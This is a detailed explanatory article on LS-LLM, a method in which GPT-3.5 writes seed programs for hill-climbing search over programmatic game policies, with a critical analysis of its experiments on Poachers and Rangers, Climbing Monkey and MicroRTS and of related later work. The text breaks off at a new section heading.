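# Language models as a starting point for local search over programmatic policies: the work of Sadmine, Baier and Lelis

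## Policies written as programs, and why they are hard to find

LS-LLM (Local Search with LLM) is a method for producing computer programs that play games. A large language model (LLM) writes a first program, and a local search then improves it by trying many small changes and keeping the best. Quazi Asif Sadmine introduced the method in a master's thesis at the University of Alberta in May 2024, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Speeding Up Local Search Algorithms*. Levi Lelis supervised the thesis, and Hendrik Baier of Eindhoven University of Technology advised on it. In November 2024 the three published the work in Transactions on Machine Learning Research as *Language Models Speed Up Local Search for Finding Programmatic Policies*. They claim that a search starting from a model-written program needs fewer games to reach a given level of play than the same search without a model. They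 add that the method is cheap because it calls the model only before each search begins. Their experiments used GPT-3.5, so the scores apply to that model and not to current ones.

### Programs as policies

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation. Papers about games often use the word "strategy" instead. Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward after each step. The agent needs a policy that maximizes the expected return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the Rs are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

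Most reinforcement learning today stores the policy in the weights of a neural network, whereas a programmatic policy is a computer program. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) describe the two as different classes of policies to choose from. The first class contains a policy for every setting of a network architecture's weights, and the second contains one for every program in a programming language.

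*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example from a car-racing simulator, where an algorithm searched for a program to control the accelerator. The program it found is three lines long and uses two of the car's 29 sensors, one for the position on the track and one for engine speed. If the car is within 0.001 units of the centre line, the program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale; otherwise it sets a target of 0.40. A standard feedback formula then sets the accelerator based on the gap between the target and the recent readings.

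Someone who knows the notation can see what this program does, and can change 0.44 to another number without retraining. The first motive for programmatic policies is that people may be able to read and edit them. Verma and colleagues also wanted programs that verification software can check for particular properties. Researchers also hope that a short program in a restricted language will generalize to new situations, such as an unfamiliar track, better than a large network does. Sadmine, Baier and Lelis take these motives from earlier work and do not test them. The two main motives, interpretability and generalization, remain open to question. Bashir (2024) noted in *LINT* that nobody had systematically evaluated how interpretable such programs are, and Rajabpour and colleagues got neural policies to generalize as well as programs on several common benchmarks.

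### A small language and its trees

Researchers seldom look for policies in a full language such as Python. They define a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for one kind of task, and a grammar fixes which programs belong to it. Sadmine and colleagues explain the idea with a toy grammar of three lines:

```
I → if(B) then C
C → C C | c1 | c2
B → b1 | b2
```

Each arrow is a rule for replacing the symbol on its left, and the vertical bars separate alternatives. I, B and C are non-terminals, meaning that they still need replacing. The terminals, such as b1 and c2, appear in the finished program. In a game, b1 might stand for the test "an enemy is near" and c1 for the command "attack". To write the program "if b1 then c1 c2", one starts with I, replaces B with b1, splits C into two Cs, and replaces these with c1 and c2. A syntax tree records those choices:

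```
I
├─ if
├─ B
│  └─ b1
├─ then
└─ C
   ├─ C
   │  └─ c1
   └─ C
      └─ c2
```

The grammar determines which policies can be written. Every program in the toy language has one condition followed by one or more commands. The language has no "else" and no loop, so it cannot express a policy that needs either. It is still infinite, because C can split any number of times. There are 2 × 2²⁰ programs with exactly twenty commands, or about two million. A designer therefore wants a language that is as small as possible while still containing good policies.

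### Hill climbing

Sadmine and colleagues search such a space with stochastic hill climbing, a simple form of local search. The standard version begins with a random program. To generate it, the algorithm starts from I and applies a random rule to the leftmost non-terminal until only terminals remain. If all rules for a symbol are equally likely, the toy grammar produces "if b1 then c1 c2" with probability 1/54, since the chance is one half for b1 and one third each for splitting C, for c1 and for c2. Two thirds of the random programs have a single command, so long programs are rare.

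The algorithm next generates k neighbours of this program; k was 1,000 in the LS-LLM experiments. For each neighbour, it picks a random non-terminal in the syntax tree, deletes everything below it, and generates a replacement by the same random procedure. If it picks B in the tree above, b1 may become b2 while the commands stay the same. If it picks the upper C, a single c2 may replace both commands. If it picks I, it regenerates the whole program.

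Then the algorithm runs every neighbour in the environment and measures its return. (If the environment is random, the runs give only an estimate.) If the best neighbour scores higher than the current program, the algorithm makes it the current program and generates k neighbours of it. If no neighbour scores higher, the climb has reached a local optimum and stops. A much better program may exist elsewhere, but no single replacement the algorithm tried leads towards it. The algorithm therefore restarts from a new random program. When its time runs out, it returns the best program from all the climbs.

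### Why the search has little to guide it

Training a neural network involves far less guesswork than searching for a program. The weights are real numbers, and a tiny change in a weight usually changes the network's output by a tiny amount. This makes it possible to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust all the weights at once. Programs usually have no gradient, because there is no command halfway between c1 and c2. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) point out in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that some simple languages do allow gradient descent, including one whose programs amount to decision trees. Languages with loops generally do not allow it.

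The scores of neighbouring programs do little to guide the search. Verma and colleagues found that they can vary irregularly, so that a single replacement ruins a good program. Elsewhere the scores do not vary, because a small change to a losing program usually gives another losing program, and many changes have no effect on behaviour. For example, changing the command c1 in "if False then c1" has no effect because c1 never runs.

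Moraes and Lelis (2024), in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, measured how common such wasted changes are in MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game made for research. They generated 50 random programs and 1,000 neighbours of each, and compared their actions on three maps. On average, 19% of the neighbours behaved exactly like the original. When the replacement branches came from a library of fragments with different behaviours, the share fell to 1%, and hill climbing found clearly stronger policies on five of six maps with the same number of games. However, another run of learning has to produce the library first.

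In another branch of program synthesis, researchers look for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs, and they train a model to guide the search before it begins. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, give the example of a program that takes a list of numbers, keeps the negative ones, multiplies them by four and sorts them from highest to lowest. The output contains clues to the program because its numbers are all negative, divisible by four and in descending order. Balog and colleagues generated many programs, ran them on suitable inputs, and trained a neural network to predict from the inputs and outputs which functions a program contains. The search then tried the most likely functions first, which made it about ten times faster than strong methods without the network.

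This works because practice problems are very easy to make. Running any program on some inputs yields a problem with a known answer, and these problems resemble the ones the system will meet later. But an agent that learns by acting has no list of correct outputs, and often does not know its environment before learning starts. Games make this harder, as Sadmine's thesis shows with an example about a national park. Poachers attack gate 3, and the rangers' search returns a program that defends gates 1 and 3. The poachers must then beat that particular program, and nobody could have trained a guide on this problem beforehand because it did not exist. Sadmine, Baier and Lelis conclude only that it is unclear how to transfer the approach.

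Two earlier systems, LEAPS and HPRL, train a neural network in advance to turn programs into lists of numbers and back, so that nearby lists stand for programs with similar behaviour. The search then moves through this "latent space" instead of changing the programs directly. Carvalho and colleagues compared latent-space search with plain hill climbing over programs on ten tasks for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid, allowing each method a million program evaluations. Hill climbing matched the best latent-space method on seven tasks, all with perfect scores, and did better on the other three.

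The clearest difference came on DoorKey, a task where the robot earns half the reward for picking up a marker that opens a door and the other half for reaching a goal behind it. All the latent-space methods stopped at 0.50, while hill climbing over programs averaged 0.84. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the results to the shape of the two spaces, since climbs from random starting points got stuck less often among the programs than among the lists of numbers. But very few single climbs on DoorKey got past 0.50, and the high average depended on many restarts.

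Other experiments also show that the starting point matters a great deal. Verma and colleagues reported that their search was quite sensitive to its first program. In MicroRTS, Moraes and Lelis started some searches from a policy learned on a different map, and on most maps this alone gave much stronger play than learning from scratch. LS-LLM instead gets its seed program, the program from which the search starts, from a language model that has never played the game.

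### Best responses and self-play

Hill climbing needs a score for every program, and in a two-player game the score depends on the opponent. Sadmine and colleagues hold the opponent fixed, which makes it part of the environment and turns the game into an ordinary MDP with a single learner. A policy that does as well as possible against this opponent is a best response to it, which the search approximates in practice.

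A best response may be a poor policy in general, because it can depend on a weakness that the next opponent does not have. Self-play addresses this by finding a best response for one player, then a best response to that policy for the other player, and so on. Ideally, the process ends with a policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible.

Self-play algorithms differ in which past opponents a new policy has to face. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the differences with the park game, in which the rangers win if they defend every gate that the poachers attack.

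In iterated best response, each side responds only to the opponent's latest policy, so the policies can cycle. With two gates, for example, the rangers defend gate 2, so the poachers attack gate 1. The rangers then switch to gate 1, the poachers attack gate 2, and the rangers return to gate 2 without ever having defended both.

Fictitious play scores a policy by its average return against all earlier opponents. Once those opponents include attacks on both gates, only a policy that defends both can beat them all. But each evaluation now takes a match against every earlier opponent, and the number of opponents keeps growing.

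The third algorithm, Local Learner or 2L, also adds each new opponent but drops those that give the search no further information. For example, once the poachers face a ranger policy that defends gates 1 and 2, an older policy that defends only gate 2 is redundant, because the newer one stops every attack the older one stops.

2L can drop an opponent by mistake, because it evaluates opponents using only the policies that the search tries. Moraes and colleagues therefore also test each new policy against the dropped opponents. If a dropped opponent beats the new policy, that opponent returns to the list and the search runs again. In their three test games, 2L never did worse than the other algorithms and often did much better. Sadmine and colleagues chose it to supply the opponents for LS-LLM.

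## The method, worked through on two simple games

LS-LLM changes only the starting point of hill climbing. In self-play, an ordinary search starts from the last best response it found, whereas LS-LLM starts from a program that a language model has just written in response to the current opponent. The edits that follow are still random, and the model does not help choose among them.

### The algorithm

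Sadmine and colleagues give the algorithm in nine lines. Below, π and π′ are programs, F and F′ are descriptions of how those programs performed, and B is the number of requests to the model.

```
1  π ← ask the model for a program
2  F ← run π and describe the outcome
3  repeat B − 1 times:
4      π′ ← ask the model again, showing it F
5      F′ ← run π′ and describe the outcome
6      if π′ has a higher return than π:
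7          π ← π′
8          F ← F′
9  return the result of hill climbing from π
```

The first request describes the game and the DSL. LS-LLM runs the program it gets back, describes the outcome in words, and adds that description to the next request. It keeps the best program so far, and after B requests it uses that program as the seed for hill climbing. A losing seed can still be useful if a few edits would make it win.

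In the experiments, B was 5, each step of hill climbing tried k = 1,000 neighbours, and each search had 2,000 seconds. A climb that got stuck early restarted from the same seed rather than a random program. A poor seed therefore handicaps every climb, although an edit at the root of the syntax tree can still replace the whole program.

Using the model only for the seed keeps the number of requests low. LS-LLM makes five requests per search, while a method that used the model to write every neighbour would need 1,000 per step. Self-play runs a separate search for each best response, so twenty best responses take 100 requests, plus one for the initial policy.

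The prompt shows the model only the latest of the opponents 2L has kept, because GPT-3.5 accepted a limited amount of text. The model may therefore write a program that beats the latest opponent but loses to an older one. Hill climbing can fix this because it scores each neighbour against the full set.

Sadmine's thesis contains an earlier version of the algorithm that can stop early. It checks each program as soon as the model has written it, and if the program beats every opponent in the set, LS-LLM returns it and skips the remaining requests and the search. The version in the article always makes all B requests and then runs the search. In a game that ends only in a win or a loss, no neighbour can score higher than a seed that already beats every opponent, so the search plays thousands of games without improving on that seed.

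### The two games

Moraes and colleagues designed both games to be trivial for people and hard for a search over programs. Poachers and Rangers is the park game of the previous section, and Sadmine, Baier and Lelis gave the park 60 gates. The rangers write their programs in this language:

```
S → S A | A
A → defend(n)
n → 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 59 | 60
```

The poachers have the same language with "attack" in place of "defend". A program may name any number of gates, so the rangers cannot lose if they defend all 60. But the language has no loops, so the program that does this needs 60 separate instructions instead of the line or two it would take with a loop. Sadmine and colleagues left loops out because they wanted a problem that is hard for search but possibly easy for a system with general knowledge.

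In Climbing Monkey, two monkeys climb a tree, and the one that reaches the higher branch wins. If they reach the same branch, the game is a draw. A monkey must take the branches in order, and an instruction that skips a branch has no effect. The program "climb(1) climb(2) climb(20)" therefore gets the monkey only to branch 2. The language for this game has no loops either. The tree has no top, so no program is optimal, and a longer correct program always beats a shorter one.

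The games also differ in how many past opponents a player needs to remember. Rangers need to remember many, but a monkey needs only the one that climbed highest. Moraes and colleagues found that fictitious play did worst in the monkey game because it also played matches against all the others.

### What the model is told

LS-LLM uses three prompts for each game. The "initial" prompt produces the first policy, when there is no opponent yet. It describes the game, lists the grammar, explains the symbols and asks for a very strong strategy. The "first attempt" prompt adds the opponent's program, for example attack(1), and asks for a program that defeats it.

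The "feedback attempt" prompt also includes a program that failed and an account of the match. In the printed example for the park game, the rangers answered attack(1) with defend(60). According to the prompt, they defended one gate but not gate 1, which the poachers attacked. The model then has to analyse why the program lost and write a better one. In MicroRTS, the feedback is a sample of ten actions from the match.

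The prompts leave out some of the rules. Sadmine points out that the Climbing Monkey prompt gives the goal as defeating the other monkey but doesn't say that the higher monkey wins. The prompt also omits the rule against skipping branches, so the model has to infer it from feedback such as the printed example, where a monkey that follows "climb(1) climb(2) climb(4) climb(8) climb(16)" reaches branch 2 and its opponent reaches branch 3.

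The prompts help a great deal in other respects. The grammar for the park game lists the gate numbers in order, with dots in the middle, and the instructions require the model to write out the missing numbers. The perfect program for the rangers is that list with "defend" in front of each number. The model can also read the opponent's program, whereas hill climbing uses only scores and has to find by trial and error which gates the poachers attack.

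### An example with six gates

The thesis illustrates the method with a park of six gates and a budget of two requests. The poachers play "attack(1) attack(3)", and the rangers need a best response.

1. LS-LLM shows the model the poachers' program, and the model answers "defend(1) defend(2)".
2. LS-LLM plays the two programs against each other. The rangers lose, because gate 3 is open.
3. LS-LLM repeats the request and adds that the poachers attacked gate 3 and the rangers did not defend it.
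4. The model answers "defend(1) defend(2) defend(3)", which wins. The thesis version returns this program without any search.

The answer contains more than it needs to, since "defend(1) defend(3)" would also have won.

With a budget of one request, hill climbing would have started from "defend(1) defend(2)". Changing the 2 to a 3 would repair this program in a single edit. Its syntax tree has six non-terminals, two each of S, A and n. If the search picks the second n or the A above it, it has a one in six chance of drawing a 3. Each edit therefore has at least a 1 in 18 chance of success, so a batch of 1,000 neighbours would almost certainly contain a repaired program. LS-LLM is meant for this situation, in which the model writes a nearly correct program and the search fixes it.

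### Why random edits miss the last gate

With 60 gates, a successful edit is far less likely. Suppose the rangers' program has 59 instructions, one for every gate except gate 60, and the poacher policies in 2L's set together attack all 60 gates. A successful edit must add defend(60) and keep the other 59 gates covered. The syntax tree has 59 non-terminals of each kind, or 177 in total, and the search picks one of them at random.

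Picking an n or an A replaces one instruction with another, so it can close gate 60 only by opening a different gate. Picking an S can make the program longer, but it also deletes every instruction below that S. The most promising choice is the lowest S, which has only one instruction below it, say defend(1). The search picks this S with probability 1/177.

The replacement must then contain both defend(1) and defend(60). If all rules for a symbol are equally likely, one replacement in four has exactly two instructions, and these are for the right two gates with probability 2/60², or 1 in 1,800. Longer replacements can also succeed, which raises the overall chance to about 1 in 950. Multiplying this by 1/177, and adding the small chance of success at the higher S nodes, gives about one successful edit in 160,000.

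Each step tries 1,000 edits, so about one step in 160 would find the missing gate. The search would need some 160,000 matches for this last gate alone, but a computer can play a game this simple very quickly, so the search may well find it eventually. Spare instructions improve the odds. If the program contained defend(30) twice, the search could change either copy to defend(60), and about one edit in 2,700 would do so.

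The grammar also affects how hard the last gate is to find. Sadmine illustrates the search with a slightly different language, in which one A can expand into two. This rule generates long programs much more often, which makes the gate far easier to find unless the software limits program length.

In Climbing Monkey, an edit can also undo earlier progress. If it changes climb(2) in a program that climbs 50 branches, the monkey stops at branch 1 and the 48 later instructions have no effect.

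### Results

Sadmine and colleagues compared LS-LLM, with 2L choosing the opponents, to three baselines: iterated best response, fictitious play and 2L. The baselines used the same hill climbing but no language model. The results are averages over 30 runs of each system.

| Game | LS-LLM | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Poachers and Rangers | all 60 gates in under 20 games | slow progress |
| Climbing Monkey | almost 700 branches within 100 games | fewer than 100 branches |

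The explanation is that the model often writes more instructions than it needs, as the six-gate example showed. When the poachers play attack(1), the shortest winning answer is defend(1), and a random search is most likely to find a short program. The model often wrote "defend(1) defend(2) defend(3)" instead. When one monkey climbed four branches, the model often replied with a program that climbed ten. A best response only has to beat the current opponents, so the extra instructions give no immediate advantage, but they bring the program closer to one that beats every opponent.

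In Climbing Monkey, Sadmine saw the model sometimes give answers such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 instead of continuing the obvious sequence. Sadmine reports that the feedback prompt helped the model correct them.

According to the thesis, however, in most runs of the park game the initial prompt alone produced a program that defended every gate, so neither feedback nor search was needed.

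### What the comparison leaves open

Both games reward a player for counting upwards. A model that can write the numbers from 1 to 60 can win the first, and in the second it can copy the opponent's program and add a few more branches. Sadmine and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's training data predates the publication of both games, so the model could not have memorized solutions. But a model can fill in a numbered list without having seen the park game. The results are good evidence that a model can supply a pattern that random edits would take very long to find, but weak evidence that a model-written seed helps hill climbing, because hill climbing contributed little. Sadmine and colleagues attribute most of the progress in Climbing Monkey to the model's own answers. They did not run the model without search, which would have measured its contribution directly.

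LS-LLM also started self-play from a policy supplied by the model, while each baseline started from a randomly generated program. Under the grammar above, half of all random programs defend a single gate. In most park runs, LS-LLM already had a complete solution before it computed any best response, and 2L without a model would presumably have done just as well from the same starting policy.

No experiment gave the baselines a model-written opening policy, or LS-LLM a random one, so the results do not separate the benefit of a good opening policy from the benefit of seeding each later search. The problem is smaller in Climbing Monkey, where the tree has no top and a good opening policy cannot finish the game. Much of LS-LLM's lead there probably comes from seeding the later searches.

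The researchers also do not specify, in either the article or the thesis, which games they counted. The article measures sample efficiency by the number of games a system plays, and the graphs for these two games end at 100. But a single step of hill climbing with 1,000 neighbours takes at least 1,000 games, so if the graphs counted every game, the baselines' first step would not fit on them.

The axis may count rounds of self-play, with one game for each new policy. If so, the graphs show how much each best response improves on the last, but not how much search it took to find, which is what LS-LLM is supposed to reduce.

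Alternatively, the software may count every match but play far fewer than the article's description implies. The hill climbing of Moraes and colleagues moves to the first neighbour that does better, without evaluating a full batch first. If the search also stopped as soon as it had a winning program, the easiest best responses would take few matches to find. About one random program in 30 defends a given gate, so 100 matches would be enough to find roughly three such responses, and the baselines would indeed look slow. Moraes and colleagues state that they counted the matches needed to synthesize a strategy, and they plotted the results for both games on a logarithmic axis.

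Under either reading, LS-LLM comes out ahead in the park game because its first program usually wins without a search. But nobody can calculate how many matches it saved without knowing which ones the graphs include. Checking the released code should settle that.

The MicroRTS graphs have the same label and end at 50,000 games. If each neighbour plays one match from each starting position against a single opponent, 50,000 matches are enough for only 25 full steps of hill climbing.

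## The strategy game MicroRTS, and where the model's help comes from

MicroRTS is a much better test of LS-LLM than the two counting games, because GPT-3.5 usually could not win it alone. Sadmine and colleagues report that the model wrote winning programs only in the early rounds of self-play, when the opponents were weak. After that, hill climbing had to start from programs that lost.

### The game and its language

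In MicroRTS, two players command units on a grid in real time. A Base stores resources and trains Workers, who gather more resources, fight, and construct buildings such as Barracks. Barracks train soldiers. Light units are fast, Heavy units are slow and hard to destroy, and Ranged units are fragile but can attack from a distance. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's units and buildings.

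Sadmine and colleagues used three maps, on which the players start with very different means:

| Map | Each player starts with | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| NoWhereToRun, 9×8 | one Base with 5 resources, no Workers | a column of resource cells divides the map |
| DoubleGame, 24×24 | two Bases with 5 resources each, four Workers | a wall divides the map, and resource cells fill its only gap |
| BWDistantResources, 32×32 | one Base with 20 resources, one Worker | two L-shaped obstacles, with resources in two corners |

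The starting position can decide a match, so each pair of policies plays twice on a map and swaps sides in between.

The DSL for this game, Microlanguage, is far richer than the languages for the park and the tree. It has loops, if-then-else, 14 tests and seven commands. One test checks whether the opponent has a given number of units of some type. The commands build, train, harvest, attack, move towards a unit, move away, or wait and attack whatever comes into range. With all possible parameters, the commands give 999 different instructions. Almost half of them cannot work, because they would build a soldier or train a building, but the grammar allows them. No command sends a unit to a chosen cell, so a program can set a general plan but cannot steer units precisely.

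GPT-3.5 wrote the program below for the 32×32 map, in reply to an opponent from self-play. The notes on the right explain each line.

```
for(Unit u)                        for each of the player's units:
    u.build(Barracks, Right, 1)    a Worker builds one Barracks
    u.train(Ranged, Down, 10)      the Barracks trains up to ten Ranged units
    u.attack(Strongest)            units attack the strongest enemy
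    u.train(Light, Left, 5)        the Barracks trains up to five Light units
    u.attack(Closest)              units attack the nearest enemy
```

Earlier lines in a loop take priority over later ones, so the player gets Light units only after ten Ranged units, and only if resources remain. The last line probably does little, since attack(Strongest) has already given the units a target.

The program never gathers resources or trains a Worker, so its whole army must come from the 20 resources in the Base at the start. On the 9×8 map it would achieve nothing, because a player there has no Worker to build the Barracks.

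The paper also prints a second program that the model wrote against the same opponent. This one chooses which soldiers to train based on the enemy's army, for example training Heavy units if the enemy has five Ranged ones. Like the first, it does not gather resources. Sadmine and colleagues concede that the two programs might not play well, but regard them as templates that the search can turn into effective policies.

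That is plausible. If an edit put a harvest command before the first attack, the Worker could bring in resources for more soldiers. This would help even before another edit added more Workers, so a search that accepts only improvements could make the repairs one at a time. But the examples don't show how the search changed what the model wrote.

### The tenfold result

Sadmine and colleagues ran LS-LLM and the three baselines 30 times on each map, up to 50,000 games per run. They measured strength by the winning rate:

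winning rate = (wins + ½ × draws) / matches

A policy with 5 wins, 2 losses and 3 draws scores (5 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.65. The graphs show how each system's policy scored at each stage against the final policies of the other three systems, reached after 50,000 games.

LS-LLM did much better than all the baselines on all three maps. On the 32×32 map, 2L without a language model needed about ten times as many games as LS-LLM to reach a winning rate of roughly 60%. 2L was a strong baseline, having come second in the 2023 MicroRTS competition, behind a human-written program.

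The tenfold figure probably overstates the difference, because the two systems faced different opponents. Both played the final policies of iterated best response and fictitious play, but LS-LLM also played those of 2L, while 2L also played those of LS-LLM, the strongest of the four systems. A 2L policy that won every match against the other two baselines and lost every match against LS-LLM would score only 67%, so a score of 60% was harder for 2L to reach. Testing every system against the same opponents would have avoided this.

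The figure also comes from one threshold on one map. It counts games, not money or time, and it is unclear which games the graphs include. LS-LLM's requests to the model cost money, and its searches had the same time limit as the baselines'.

### Missing comparisons and possible leaks

None of the baselines was a neural network. Sadmine and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model speeds up the search for programs, which a neural baseline would not show. They add that the 2023 competition already showed how neural policies and programs compare. A neural policy did better on small maps, where it could learn to control single units precisely, while programs did better on large maps, where the DSL's ready-made commands help with long-range plans such as training strong units and getting them to the enemy. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open whether LS-LLM learns faster than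 a neural network on these maps.

They also left out programs in the form of decision trees and finite-state machines. The usual methods for finding these start from a trained neural network, so there is no obvious way to use a starting program from a language model.

GPT-3.5 might also have seen solutions during training. Sadmine and colleagues say its training data ends in September 2021, while in Sadmine's thesis the date is January 2022. They knew of one relevant source from before the cutoff, a 2021 repository by Mariño and colleagues with programs in an earlier version of Microlanguage. The functions and their parameters had changed so much that none of those programs runs in the new version. Mariño and colleagues also had not used the 9×8 or 32×32 map.

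This makes it very unlikely that the model copied a finished program. It could still have learned strategy from the old programs, even though they no longer run, and the argument about maps doesn't cover the 24×24 map. But the model was supposed to bring general knowledge to the game, and Sadmine and colleagues acknowledge that it knew something about MicroRTS. Their claim requires only that it had no ready-made answers.

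### Removing the feedback

Sadmine and colleagues tested two modified versions of LS-LLM on the 9×8 map to find out where the advantage came from. One version left out the ten sampled match entries that normally serve as feedback.

Each entry lists what a player's units were doing at one moment, in a compact code such as this:

```
(Rg(25)(0, (5,4), 1, 0),att_loc(7,6))
```

Here player 0's Ranged unit, number 25, stands at (5,4) and attacks player 1's Base at (7,6). By the last entry of the printed example, a number beside that Base has dropped from 10 to 2. This number is apparently the Base's health, though the prompt includes no explanation of it. A reader can work out from a few such entries that the opponent wins by shooting at the Base.

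Without the entries, LS-LLM did only about as well as the baselines, even though the model still wrote the opening policy and a seed for every search. So a model-written opening policy was not enough to give LS-LLM a lead on this MicroRTS map, whereas in the park game a good opening policy could explain the whole lead.

Sadmine and colleagues conjecture that the model used the entries to check its plans. GPT-3.5 often explained its programs, for instance by saying that Ranged units would protect the Base. If no Ranged units then appeared in the match because resources had run out, the model could give harvesting a higher priority in its next attempt. The printed example would allow such a check, because the failed program puts training Heavy units before training Ranged ones, yet the ten entries contain no Heavy unit.

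Nobody tested whether the model used the entries in this way. They may have given it more information about the opponent's plan than about its own, or the extra text may just have made its five attempts more varied. Entries from an unrelated match would have been a useful control, because they would add text but no relevant information.

Their other conjecture is that the model helps the search explore different kinds of policy. The best policies on the 9×8 map need Ranged units. The model's programs trained these units early, while the search alone took longer to discover them. However, Sadmine and colleagues did not measure how varied the model's programs were. In the printed examples, the two attempts for the 32×32 map are very different, but the failed program in the feedback prompt is nearly a copy of the opponent's, with one more training command and a few changed parameters.

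### Replacing the names with codes

In the other version, Sadmine and colleagues replaced the names in Microlanguage with codes. The test hasNumberOfUnits became b1, the command harvest became c5, and Ranged became t3. The prompt still explained each code in English. LS-LLM then did about as well as iterated best response but worse than fictitious play and 2L. Sadmine and colleagues concluded that much of the model's useful knowledge came from the names.

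The result also shows that a bad seed can do harm, since on this map 2L's latest best response was a better starting point than a program the model had written.

The prompts, as printed in the article's appendix, contain an error that affects this experiment. The explanation of the attack command reads "Sends N Worker units to harvest resources", which is word for word the explanation of harvest. The attack command takes a criterion for choosing an enemy, such as the closest or the strongest, not a number N, so somebody probably copied the wrong line.

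With the original names, the mistake may not have mattered much, because the name "attack(Closest)" suggests what the command does. In the coded prompt the command is called c4, and the explanation again mentions only harvesting, so nothing in the prompt indicates that c4 attacks. A model relying on the prompt could still write programs that fight by moving units towards the enemy and using c6, which makes a unit wait and attack enemies within range. But it would lack a correct description of c4, the main command for winning the game.

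If GPT-3.5 received the prompts as printed, the experiment removed both the names and the only correct information about attacking, so the drop in performance may overstate how much the names matter.

This is an inference from the printed text. The same error appears in all four MicroRTS prompts in the thesis, including the coded one, so it was not introduced when the article was prepared. But the printed prompts may differ from those the software sent. For example, the sampled entries in the feedback prompt for the 32×32 map place the Bases at (1,1) and (7,6), their positions on the 9×8 map, and this mistake could be only in the appendix.

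The wrong explanation can't account for everything. Sadmine saw the model try to build soldiers with the coded commands, although players can only train them. The prompt explains building as "Builds N units of type T", which doesn't exclude soldiers. The names "build" and "train" probably help because in many strategy games players build structures and train soldiers. Names seem to have affected GPT-3.5's output, but the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how much.

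Both follow-up experiments used the smallest map, 9×8, but the tenfold result comes from the largest. The experiments help to explain LS-LLM's lead on that smallest map, but the reasons for its lead on the larger maps could be different. The graphs also compare each altered version with the baselines, not with the full LS-LLM.

### Newer evidence on feedback

More recent work also suggests that the content of the feedback matters, even for much stronger models. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python policies for two games in which ten agents share resources. All ten agents ran the same program, which the model revised three times with no local search in between.

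In one condition, the model received its previous program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received measures of how evenly the agents shared the reward, how late in the game they could still collect it, and two further aspects of group behaviour. In both conditions, the model was told to maximize reward.

The extra measures helped most in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents give up time and reward to clean a river. Gallego scored each program by the total reward of all ten agents per time step:

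| Model | No revision | Reward only | Reward and other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |

In Gathering, where the agents only have to share out the apples without fighting, the two kinds of feedback gave very similar results. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can have opposite causes. If too few agents clean, the apples stop growing, and if too many clean, what they lose by cleaning cancels the gains. The model cannot tell from the reward alone which mistake it has made, a problem Gallego calls "feedback aliasing". It can tell from the other measures, because too little cleaning makes the apples run out early, and too much leaves the cleaners with much less reward than the rest.

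The programs fit this explanation. Given the extra measures, the model wrote a policy that assigns more cleaners as pollution rises, whereas only four of the ten agents ever clean in the policy it wrote with reward alone. But these are selected examples, and Gallego made only three runs per condition. Gemini's results in Cleanup also overlap widely between conditions, ranging from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the extra measures.

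A defeat in MicroRTS is at least as ambiguous as a low reward in Cleanup. A player may lose because it ran out of resources or because it left its Base unguarded. The sampled entries could help the model tell these causes apart, which would explain why LS-LLM needed them.

Reward alone still helped a great deal in Gallego's experiment, whereas LS-LLM without match entries had no advantage over ordinary search. But Gallego measured improvement over the same model's first program, while Sadmine and colleagues compared LS-LLM with other search systems. An average reward also gives more information than a win or a loss.

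### Newer evidence on names

Current models depend much less on meaningful names than GPT-3.5 apparently did. The best evidence comes from planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. They gave the models each task twice, once with ordinary names and once with every name replaced by a random string. A program checked whether the plans worked.

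| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-4.1 solved some tasks with the names but none without them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer without them. The best conventional planner in the comparison, which is unaffected by names, solved 234 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none with or without the names, so the tasks were too hard to show how much it relied on names.

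In four of the eight kinds of task, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. In the other four, it never identified the puzzle and solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names. But it wrote much longer chains of reasoning when the names were random.

On easier problems, the harm from disguising names can be hard to see in the success rate. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks from the PlanBench collection without special tools. Two of the four sets of tasks had disguised names, and the success rates differed very little between sets.

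Planning tasks differ from writing a policy for a game against an adapting opponent, but results on them make it doubtful that the coded-names effect would be as large for a current model. Unlike the coded MicroRTS prompt, a planning task states exactly when each action is possible and what it changes, so random names remove hints but leave the facts in place. The MicroRTS prompt, as printed, also contained a factual error. Even a model that needed no help from names would have to work out what c4 does from programs that use it and the matches they play.

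## Other ways to use model-written programs, and whether people can read the results

LS-LLM uses the language model only to write a program for the search to start from. Other systems use the model to write fragments of programs, to write the whole policy, or to work alongside a search. Most of them use stronger models than GPT-3.5, so they provide better evidence about whether search still helps when the model is stronger.

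### Whole programs as starting points

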